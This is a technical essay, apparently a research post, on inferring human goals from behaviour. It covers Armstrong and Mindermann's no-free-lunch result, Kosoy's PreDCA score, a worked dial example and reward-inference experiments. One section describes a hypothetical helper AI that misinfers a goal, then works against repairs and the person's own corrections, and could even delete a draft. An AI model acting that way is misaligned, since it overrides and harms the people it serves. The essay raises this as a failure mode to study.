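The usual way around such results is to prefer simple explanations. Here that means choosing the compatible pair with the shortest description, K(p, R). The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann is that this doesn't help, because three useless pairs are always among the shortest:

- The planner follows the observed policy whatever the reward, and the reward function gives everything 0.
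- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function is the exact-copy utility.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the exact-copy utility with a minus sign. On this reading, the agent always does what it likes least.

The proof that these pairs are short compares them with the shortest compatible pair, whatever that is:

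1. Applying the planner of the shortest pair to its reward function gives the policy. The instruction "apply this planner to this reward function" is short.
2. Each of the three useless pairs can be built from the policy by another short instruction, such as "ignore the reward and do this".
3. Each useless pair is therefore longer than the shortest pair by at most the length of these instructions. We call this the conversion cost.

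A similar argument applies to reversed goals. Given a planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs cancel when −p is applied to −R, which gives p(R). If the intended pair describes a person who pursues happiness with some success, the reversed pair describes a person who pursues misery and is very bad at it. The two pairs predict the same behaviour, and their description lengths differ by at most the number of bits needed to convert one into the other.

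These proofs assume a programming language in which the conversions are short. The results would fail in a language designed to give the intended pair a one-bit program and every other pair an extremely long one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that ordinary languages aren't like this. Finding the highest reward, for example, takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann check whether a penalty for computing time would change the result. It doesn't exclude the first useless pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. The second and third might be slower, since their planners have to run the policy once for each available action, but they are just as fast if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's code and take a shortcut. They also consider limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone. Neither limit would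 exclude all three pairs, because one has a trivial reward function and the other two have trivial planners. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a new pair could meet that requirement by using the first pair in half of all situations and the second in the other half.

Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that the intended pair is long is a separate conjecture (Conjecture 9), which none of this proves. They support it with three arguments. First, human biases contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full description of this bias would have to explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of the questions, so any particular set of judgements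 contains information that the policy does not. Third, people have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Some planner makes any given reward function fit any given policy | Proved |
| The three useless pairs are within the conversion cost of the shortest pair | Proved, if the conversions are short |
| The reversed pair is within the conversion cost of the original | Proved, if the conversions are short |
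| The conversions are short in ordinary programming languages | Argued |
| The intended pair for a person is well above the minimum length | Conjectured |

### Two places for the extra step

The dial agent's bias is far simpler than anything in human psychology, so we can write out the competing pairs in full. For any reward function R over the 16 settings, going one step above the best setting is the same as choosing the best setting after moving the whole reward function up by one step:

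(best x by R(x)) + 1 = best x by R(x − 1)

The left side is a biased planner with the true goal, and the right side is a perfect planner with the shifted utility. Both descriptions contain the true goal, an instruction to find the best setting, and "plus one". They differ only in where "plus one" goes, so a short instruction converts either description into the other. Their lengths therefore differ by at most the length of that conversion instruction, which depends on the programming language and not on how many days the policy covers.

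Simplicity does exclude some pairs. A planner that adds j steps fits the behaviour if the goal is shifted by 1 − j, which gives 16 compatible pairs. For example, a planner that adds three steps fits with a goal two steps below the best position. Fourteen of the pairs need two shifts, one in the planner and one in the goal. The intended pair and the perfect planner with the shifted goal need only one each. If each shift takes about 10 bits, the fourteen pairs are about 10 bits longer than these two. Description length can't separate the remaining two except through quirks of the description language.

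The intended pair remains tied even if the same bias affects many tasks. Suppose an agent has 20 dials, with a different goal for each, and turns every dial one step too far. A single clause in the planner can account for the extra step on all of them, but so can a single clause in the reward function that moves all 20 targets up by one step.

### Adding a competence term

Armstrong and Mindermann's search for the shortest pair doesn't use competence, the other term in Kosoy's score. Adding competence makes a large difference for reversed goals.

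Under the negated true goal, a policy scores higher the further its settings are from the best positions. The dial agent's total error after five days is five steps, so a list scores lower than the agent only if its total error is four steps or less. The counting method we used for the true goal gives 1 + 40 + 240 + 320 + 80 = 681 such lists out of 16^5 = 1,048,576, so 99.9 percent of lists do at least as well as the agent. The agent's competence by the negated goal is about 0.001 bits.

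The table below compares six pairs after five days, with a uniform policy prior. We chose the bit counts ourselves. We keep 15 bits for the true goal, 10 for "plus one", 22 for the policy "copy the best position, plus one" and 2 for a reward function that values everything equally. The new counts are 5 bits for "choose the best", 4 for turning a policy into its exact-copy utility, and 1 for each minus sign. "Choose the worst" is "choose the best" with a minus sign, so it takes 6 bits.

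| Planner | Reward function | Length of the pair | Competence by the reward function | Competence minus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reward and copy the best position, plus one | Everything equally good | 24 | 0 | −24 |
| Choose the best | Exact copy | 31 | 20 | −11 |
| Choose the worst | Exact copy, negated | 33 | 0 | −33 |
| Choose the best, then add one | True goal | 30 | 9.3 | −20.7 |
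| Choose the best | Shifted utility | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Choose the worst, then add one | True goal, negated | 32 | 0.001 | −32 |

By description length alone, the pair with no goal ranks first, and the reversed goal is only 2 bits behind the true one. With competence included, the pair with no goal falls below the true goal, and the reversed goal falls more than 11 bits behind it. But the shifted utility now leads the true goal by 10.7 bits, or odds of about 1,700 to 1.

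Simply adding a description of the bias to the score makes the misreading worse. Under Kosoy's original score, the shifted utility led by only 0.7 bits after five days, because the shift added 10 bits to its description and nothing to the true goal's. Once we describe the planner as well, the true goal also needs those 10 bits, for the bias. The complexity penalty then no longer favours the true goal, and the shifted utility leads from the first day.

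Competence works better as a minimum requirement. We could discard every pair whose competence is below, say, 5 bits and then choose the shortest of the rest. This would remove the pair with no goal and the two pairs with negated goals. The true goal and the shifted utility would both pass and tie at 30 bits, so the choice between them would depend on the description language.

Even the protection against reversed goals depends on the bias being small. If the agent were always four steps too high, it would do no better than a random setting does on average. Slightly more than half of all policies would then do at least as well as the agent by the true goal, and just as many would by the negated goal, so each goal would score less than 1 bit. With a larger error, the negated goal would score higher than the true one.

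### Could the intended pair be the shortest?

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Armstrong and Mindermann had not ruled out the possibility that the shortest program for generating a person's policy works by applying the person's actual planner to their actual reward function. Because building a useless pair requires the policy, each useless pair would then contain the intended pair and be slightly longer. A search in order of length would therefore find the intended pair first.

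Kokotajlo called this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. He didn't believe it himself, but he thought that none of the three arguments for Conjecture 9 counted strongly against the hypothesis. The detail in human biases shows that the intended pair is long, but we should expect every description of the behaviour to be long, because a messy network of neurons produces it. A description can also contain more information and still be shorter. The phrase "a thousand nines" includes the spelling of "thousand", which the number itself does not, yet the phrase is shorter than the number. The search for a simple method has been long, but physicists haven't finished their search for the laws of nature either, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide in physics.

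Armstrong agreed in the comments that the results about short useless pairs had much stronger formal support than the claim that the intended pair is long. He wasn't very worried about the three useless pairs themselves, since two bits of information would exclude them. But other pairs almost as bad would take their place, and excluding all of those would amount to specifying the intended pair by hand.

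Armstrong's main answer was that the intended pair contains information the policy lacks, because anyone who has the pair can calculate how far each of the person's actions falls short of the best one in every situation. He compared the policy to a compressed file that unpacks into one picture, and the intended pair to a file that unpacks into the same picture plus a second, complicated one. The second file must be larger unless there is a simple way to derive the second picture from the first. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the answer, since his hypothesis implies that the two files are about the same size. Armstrong accepted that a simple derivation was possible, but thought nobody having found one was evidence against it.

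Armstrong's argument about information is weak when the bias is small and regular. The dial agent falls one step short every day, which takes only a few bits to describe. Simplicity reduces the 16 pairs to two, and the intended pair is not much more complex than the other. A single bit would settle which is right by specifying whether "plus one" belongs to the planner or to the goal, but the policy doesn't contain that bit.

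Kokotajlo's hypothesis doesn't supply it either. Even if the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the dial agent's policy, the pair with the shifted utility is longer by at most the length of a short conversion. That difference is small and stays the same however much behaviour the policy covers. In another language, the pair with the shifted utility may be shorter.

They also disagreed about reversed goals. Armstrong said that even if one ignored everything else, simplicity couldn't distinguish a pair from its reversed version. Kokotajlo replied that one can add a pointless twist, such as a double negative, to any theory, and that a search for the simplest theory wouldn't select the twisted version because it is the original plus the twist. His argument seems right for the reversed pair, which is the intended pair plus two minus signs, though a difference of a couple of bits is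 not much protection. The argument doesn't help with the shifted utility, which moves a clause from the planner to the goal without adding anything.

Another commenter argued that if N different pairs all have about the same length, the chance that the right one is the shortest is roughly 1 in N. N grows quickly with the number of biases. Suppose a person has ten separate regular biases, and each could equally well be a clause in the planner or in the goal. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 pairs of about the same length, and only one has every clause in the right place. Kokotajlo answered that "similar" complexity is not the same complexity, and that the right pair may be simplest for a reason. That is possible, but someone would have to explain why a mistake should be shorter to write in a planner than in a goal.

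Kokotajlo himself suspected that simplicity wasn't enough. He expected the best account of human behaviour to have many components and not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. People would then have to debate which components an AI system should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on. He also gave an example in which simplicity seems to give a sensible answer. Someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, does so conspicuously, and chooses ineffective causes. We can explain this as concern for the poor plus a series of biases, or more briefly as a wish to seem concerned. Many of us would accept the shorter explanation. On the dial, neither explanation is shorter, so we can't choose between them this way.

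### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions. These are assumptions about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that nobody can derive from observation alone. To see where they enter, consider the probability of a policy given a reward function:

Pr(policy | R) = Σ Pr(policy | R, p) · Pr(p), summed over all planners p

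Without a probability for each planner, Pr(p), the left side has no value. For the dial, we can calculate how much a reasonable choice of Pr(p) would help. Suppose only two planners are possible, one that chooses the best setting and one that goes a step too high, and we believe that one agent in 100 has the second. Suppose also that the shifted utility has 1/1,024 of the true goal's prior weight, because its description is 10 bits longer. The odds in favour of the true goal are then

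(0.01 × 1,024) / 0.99 ≈ 10 to 1

Adding more days doesn't change these odds, since both pairs predict every setting exactly. If we believe that only one agent in 10,000 has the bias, the odds are about 10 to 1 for the shifted utility. If we set the planner's probability by its description length, the bias gets a probability of about one in 1,000, and the two goals are equally likely.

A belief that one agent in 100 has the bias would therefore solve the problem for the dial, but we can't get this figure by watching agents, because each biased agent would look exactly like an unbiased agent with a shifted goal. Watching them in new environments wouldn't help either if the policy already covers those environments.

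In physics, a choice between theories with identical predictions makes no practical difference. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish the two theories, but an engineer could use either one. The choice between goals does matter, because someone may act on the goal they infer. A commenter there gave the example of a person who drinks coffee every morning. The person may want coffee, or they may prefer to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. The same freedom of interpretation allows a much worse reading, in which people who avoid heroin are making a mistake, since they would want it once they had tried it. Most people immediately reject the heroin reading because of what they already believe about drugs and addiction.

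For the same reason, Armstrong distinguishes looking for someone's preferences from Dennett's practice of attributing goals to predict behaviour. He explains in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that we look for someone's preferences in order to satisfy them. A description that predicts their behaviour perfectly may be useless for that purpose.

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A machine might be able to use the same assumptions. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests that if an AI system already understood human concepts, we could give it a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat the research as roughly true. Psychologists and economists usually classify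 present bias as a bias, so a system that accepted their classification would attribute the students' cut on the day to the planner and their original plan to the goal. When a reader asked whether this would produce the right assumptions, Armstrong answered that it wouldn't, but he expected it to come much closer than other approaches.

Assuming a soft optimizer is also a normative assumption, because it fixes the planner in advance. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think it is practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how human preferences relate to behaviour. For each standard model, they derive exact conditions on how far an agent can depart from the model before the inferred reward is wrong.

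We can also learn the relation from cases where the goal is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. For the dial, we would assign targets to many agents and record their settings. If they all went one step too high, the model would learn to subtract one. On simulated robot tasks, the method inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor. But it requires new agents to make the same kinds of mistakes as the agents in the training data, and someone has to supply the correct rewards. If the agents secretly preferred to be one step above their assigned targets, the labels would be wrong and the model would subtract one when it shouldn't.

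Another option is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who holds a full house and must decide whether to call or fold. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but her opponent has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and think her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. If we could read her decision procedure, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, which would suggest she wants the money. If it instead estimated the chance from her opponent's behaviour and called when the chance was below one half, she would seem to want him to win.

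This works only if the labels on the parts of the procedure are accurate, which is itself a normative assumption. For the dial agent, the label might be all we have to separate the bias from the goal. Its whole program could be to read the best position, add one and turn the dial. If the program stores the reading as "target" before adding one, the addition looks like a mistake, but if it stores the sum as "target", the addition looks like part of the goal.

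## What goes wrong if the shifted goal is pursued, and what evidence would expose it?

If the score picks the shifted utility and a helper takes over the dial, the helper will set it one step above the best position every day, because that maximizes the shifted utility. Measured by the true goal, the helper loses one step a day, as much as the agent lost alone. A helper with the true goal would lose nothing, so the misreading removes the whole benefit of being helped.

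### A helper that protects the mistake

Until now the dial agent knew the best position and added a step anyway. Suppose instead that it looks at an old needle gauge from an angle, reads it one step too high and sets the dial to that reading. After 100 days it gets a digital gauge, and from then on it sets the dial correctly. Over 1,000 days the agent loses 100 steps. If a helper infers from the first 100 days that the goal is "one above the best position" and then takes over, the loss over the same 1,000 days is 1,000 steps, however good the new gauge is.

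The helper also has a reason to prevent repairs. Under the shifted utility, an agent that sets the dial correctly is one step off every day, so the new gauge counts as making things worse. Similarly, a helper that mistook a student's present bias for her goal would see her promise to stick to a study plan as an obstacle.

The agent could object, but once a PreDCA system is confident that it has identified the right people, it defers to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires. Kosoy lists this as a weakness of PreDCA and thinks that powerful tools for inspecting the system's reasoning would reduce the danger.

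The dial is a mild case because the agent's own behaviour already maximises the shifted utility, so on the same task the helper does no worse than the agent did. With other misreadings, the helper can do worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, but an observer who blames a taste for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A helper acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

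### Do varied situations help?

We could try to expose the mistake by having the policy cover both old-gauge days, when the agent is one step too high, and new-gauge days, when it is right. "One above the best position" then no longer fits, so the rival has to become "one above the best position on old-gauge days, and the best position on new-gauge days". We allow 10 bits for the shift, as before, and 8 bits for the trigger, the clause specifying when the shift applies.

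With a uniform policy prior, the rival's lead in competence again depends only on how many lists do at least as well as the agent by the true goal. With five days on each gauge, the agent's errors add up to five steps over ten days, and the number of lists is

Σ C(10, k) · C(5, k) · 2^k, for k from 0 to 5

This comes to 36,365 lists, which gives the rival a lead of 15.2 bits. Its description is 18 bits longer, so the true goal wins by 2.8 bits, or odds of about 7 to 1. Without the new-gauge days, the shifted utility would have won. With ten days on each gauge, the rival's lead is 32 bits, so it wins by 14 bits after the same 18-bit penalty, or odds of more than 16,000 to 1.

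| Old-gauge days | New-gauge days | Lists that do at least as well by the true goal | Rival's lead in competence | Rival's extra length | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1,683 | 10.7 | 10 | Shifted utility |
| 5 | 5 | 36,365 | 15.2 | 18 | True goal |
| 5 | 10 | 246,047 | 17.9 | 18 | True goal |
| 5 | 11 | 335,137 | 18.4 | 18 | Shifted utility with trigger |
| 6 | 6 | 369,305 | 18.5 | 18 | Shifted utility with trigger |
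| 10 | 10 | about 4.35 billion | 32.0 | 18 | Shifted utility with trigger |

In the rows with five old-gauge days, the agent makes the same five mistakes each time and serves its true goal perfectly on every added day. Yet each added day increases the rival's lead. Under the true goal, five steps of error are equally bad wherever they fall, so with each extra day there is one more day on which another policy could make them. The agent's errors all fall on old-gauge days, which looks less like an accident as the total number of days grows, and the trigger explains this pattern with a single clause.

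A new kind of situation therefore helps the true goal only once, by the length of the clause it adds to the rival goal's description. If the agent is one step off every day in that situation, the rival gains roughly 2.5 bits a day, which outweighs an 8-bit clause by the fourth day. Variety gives lasting protection only if new situations keep arriving that require new clauses and no shorter rule covers them all. A person's bias might meet these conditions if it takes a different form in every setting, but not if it appears whenever the person is tired.

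Research on inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of rewards from behaviour, gives more reason to expect varied environments to help when the demonstrator is an expert. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that, if environments differ enough in how actions lead from one state to the next, the inferred reward carries over to new environments even when it isn't fully determined. But Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this kind of uncertainty from the kind that irrationality creates. Several rewards may make the same behaviour optimal in one environment, and watching an optimal agent in enough environments can rule out the alternatives that matter. If the agent may be irrational, watching it in many tasks may not be enough to determine what it wants.

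### How the agent responds to correction

Suppose that on some days a colleague checks the dial and says "that's one too high" before the setting takes effect, and the agent turns it back. Most people would take this as strong evidence that the extra step was a mistake, but under Kosoy's score these days count exactly as new-gauge days do. The agent gets them right, and the rival needs a trigger, "unless someone has pointed it out". If the trigger takes 8 bits, every number in the table stays the same.

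To learn more from correction, we have to assume that what people do once they know the relevant facts is a better guide to their goals than what they did before. That seems safe when the colleague only reports the position of the dial, but less so when she argues for a conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles where people disagree about what is rational. When the experimenters argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. They may have noticed a mistake or given in to a confident expert.

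Manipulation makes this harder still. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a system that can replace a person's policy with one that perfectly maximizes some new reward function. On one reading, the person was rational throughout and always had a reward function that changes in that situation. On another, the reward function stayed the same and the system forced the person to act against it. Both readings predict the same actions. They say that a system overrides a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour scores poorly on that function. Applying this definition requires already knowing the reward function, so it can't tell us whether a change of behaviour was a correction.

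An agent that sees the results of its own actions may correct itself, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can learn from that. The learner sees its rewards, but the observer sees only the learner's actions. The paper mainly assumes that the learner's average loss per step, compared with the best fixed choice, shrinks towards zero. For a single repeated decision, the observer can then simply predict that the best action is whatever the learner did last. The total loss from these predictions is at most 1 more than the bound on the learner's own loss. With several states, the observer uses the learner's last action in each state. But the observer can't reliably learn how much better one action is than another, because for any method of estimating this, some learner satisfies the assumption and still keeps the estimates from improving.

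The dial agent breaks the assumption because it loses one step every day, so its average loss never falls. If it saw its losses every evening and still added the extra step ten years later, we would have to conclude under the assumption that it wanted the extra step. That conclusion is fair for a dial but doubtful for present bias, because many people still break their plans after a lifetime of feedback.

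### How the agent computes its choices

Two agents with the same settings may have reached them in different ways, and a policy can capture that difference. Kosoy considers agents that can run programs on an external computer. Such an agent's policy includes which programs it runs and how it uses the results, so in a sense it reflects what she calls the agent's "conscious thoughts". She therefore regards her measure as far from purely behavioural. She also requires that the computations attributed to an agent actually take place in the physical world. She isn't sure this is strong enough, because it doesn't seem to establish that the computations affect what the agent observes.

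Suppose the dial agent uses a calculator. Each morning it enters some measurements, asks for the best position and adds one to the answer. We can include the calculator queries in the policy, so that each day's entry is a query and a setting. If there are 1,000 possible queries, and neither candidate goal values a query for its own sake, both performance classes become 1,000 times larger for each day, so the shifted utility's lead stays the same. The policy now contains the computation, but the score doesn't connect the computation with the goal.

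We could add a rule for identifying the goal, for instance that it is whatever the agent searches for, but this rule can misread an agent. It implies that the dial agent wants the best position, since the extra step comes after the search. A bidder in a sealed auction who estimates the highest rival bid and offers one pound more makes a calculation of the same form, but she adds the pound on purpose.

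We can learn more from the computation if the mistake enters before the search. Suppose the best dial position is 7. If we ask the agent with the old gauge what it thinks the best position is, it will answer 8 and set the dial to 8. An agent that wanted to be one above the best position would answer 7 and set the dial to 8. We could also ask the graduate student how long the paper will take. An answer of two weeks suggests a mistaken estimate rather than a wish to finish late. These questions can expose a false belief but not a habit, because the original dial agent, which knows the best position and adds a step anyway, would also answer 7 and set the dial to 8.

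We also have to understand the answers. This is easy enough with a person who speaks our language and has no reason to lie. If we look inside the agent instead, we depend on having the right labels, as we did with the poker player. Armstrong and Mindermann recognize this as the old problem of symbol grounding, the question of what gives the symbols inside a system their meaning. They add that a person's "symbols", whatever those might be, are in a brain, not in a program with readable variable names.

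### Choosing between goals when the evidence runs out

If no evidence settles the matter, the helper still has to act. We can try Kosoy's two suggestions, an arbitrary choice and a risk-averse rule, on the original dial, with 10 bits for the shift.

After five days the shifted utility is only 0.7 bits ahead, so the choice is close. Tossing a coin between the two goals gives an expected loss of half a step a day, which is less than the loss from following the score. But by day 7 the true goal is 5.6 bits behind, so if we call goals ambiguous only when their totals are within 5 bits of each other, we would rule it out that day.

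A risk-averse helper might choose the setting with the smallest worst-case loss across all the goals it still considers possible. If those are only the true goal and the shifted utility, the best position and the position above it each have a worst-case loss of one step, so they tie. A more cautious helper would consider more goals, starting with "two above the best position". The agent misses this target by one step every day, just as it misses its true one, so it is equally competent by either goal. This goal's description is 10 bits longer than the true goal's, which puts it 10.7 bits behind the leading goal after five days.

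If any of the three goals could be the true one, the best position could be two steps off, and so could the position two above it. The position one above the best is never more than one step off, so the risk-averse helper chooses it and repeats the agent's mistake. Extra caution makes this more likely, because the plausible goals lie on both sides of what the agent does, and a safe compromise between them falls close to the agent's own behaviour.

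Kosoy also suggests combining PreDCA with a "Hippocratic principle", which is meant to prevent catastrophic mistakes caused by ignorance. It may well prevent disasters such as deleting the draft, but probably not the mistake at the dial, where the helper only does what the agent has always done.

### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Simulations allow a direct test, because the experimenter sets the demonstrators' goals. The demonstrators closest to the dial agent come from the robot tasks in *Supervised Reward Inference*, whose method learns from examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. In one group, a simulated robot arm always reaches for a point displaced from the goal by a fixed rule. In a harder group, the arm starts at a random position and tries to draw a circle around the mirror image of the goal. It can't always complete the circle, so averaging its positions doesn't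 even reveal where the mirror image is.

For the harder group, the researchers trained their model on 1,280 tasks with known goals, each with ten demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with the correct reward. The model then inferred rewards for new tasks from demonstrations alone, and a fresh arm learned to maximize them. On the researchers' scale, 1 means the arm is at the goal and 0 means it is as far away as when it started. The fresh arm averaged 0.93, compared with 0.96 for an arm trained on the true reward. Three standard methods that assume the demonstrations are good attempts at the task scored between −0.93 and −1.81. Their arms were on average about two to three times as far from the goal as at the start, as one would expect if they had adopted a displaced goal.

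The method handled rule-governed mistakes much better than very noisy ones. But when the rewards are unknown, as with the dial, rule-governed mistakes are harder to handle than noisy ones.

The method needed many labels, though. With only 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations in each, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.50. In a second set of tasks, in which the arm had to pick up an object and move it, the same reduction lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.02. The inferred rewards were also wrong in places the labelled situations didn't cover, and an arm sometimes learned to exploit those errors.

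According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Owain Evans and colleagues showed in 2015 that repeated mistakes distort the inferred preferences if the observer treats them as random noise. Evans and colleagues instead inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. This method requires the observer to know in advance which biases to look for.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn the bias from data instead. Their simulated agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones, some planned only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping into a neighbouring square. Others planned optimally, and each type also had a noisy version. The researchers used a neural network to model the agents' planning and inferred the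 rewards. They then planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward the resulting plan obtained.

| What the method assumed or learned | Share of the possible reward, average over all agents |
|---|---|
| Assumed that the agent was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed that the agent was a soft optimizer | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
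| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the method starts by assuming that the agent is close to optimal. Without that assumption, the method recovered almost nothing, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. This shows how much the method can depend on one rough assumption about rationality.

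Learning the bias introduced errors of its own, because the neural network was an imperfect planner. When the agent really was optimal, an exact planning method obtained 98.1 percent of the possible reward, compared with 86.9 percent for the planner learned from known rewards. The exact method, which contained no model of any bias, also obtained between 87.5 and 98.9 percent for the five biased agents without noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work so well here because an agent that eventually reaches the most rewarding square shows the observer which square that is, however odd the route. The dial agent's mistake changes where it ends up, so these high scores are poor evidence that such a mistake would do no harm. *Supervised Reward Inference* repeated the experiment with its own method, which doesn't model a planner, and came close to the maximum for every type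 of agent.

A bias can even help an observer who knows about it infer an agent's goal. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), two rewards lie beyond a hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which one it prefers.

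Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate such knowledge has to be. Their first theorem shows that when actions can vary continuously, a model of the demonstrator can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. They proved this by constructing a demonstrator whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions the observer sees, which is unlikely in practice.

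Their second theorem excludes such constructions. It assumes, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, then making the chocolate better won't turn them towards vanilla. Under a precise version of this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · average divergence between the real and the assumed behaviour

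where c is a positive constant that depends on how sharply the choice probabilities respond to changes in the reward. Hong and colleagues also found, with simulated biases and with recordings of people playing a game called Lunar Lander, that small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the bound, so watching a biased person for longer doesn't lower it, while a better model of the bias does.
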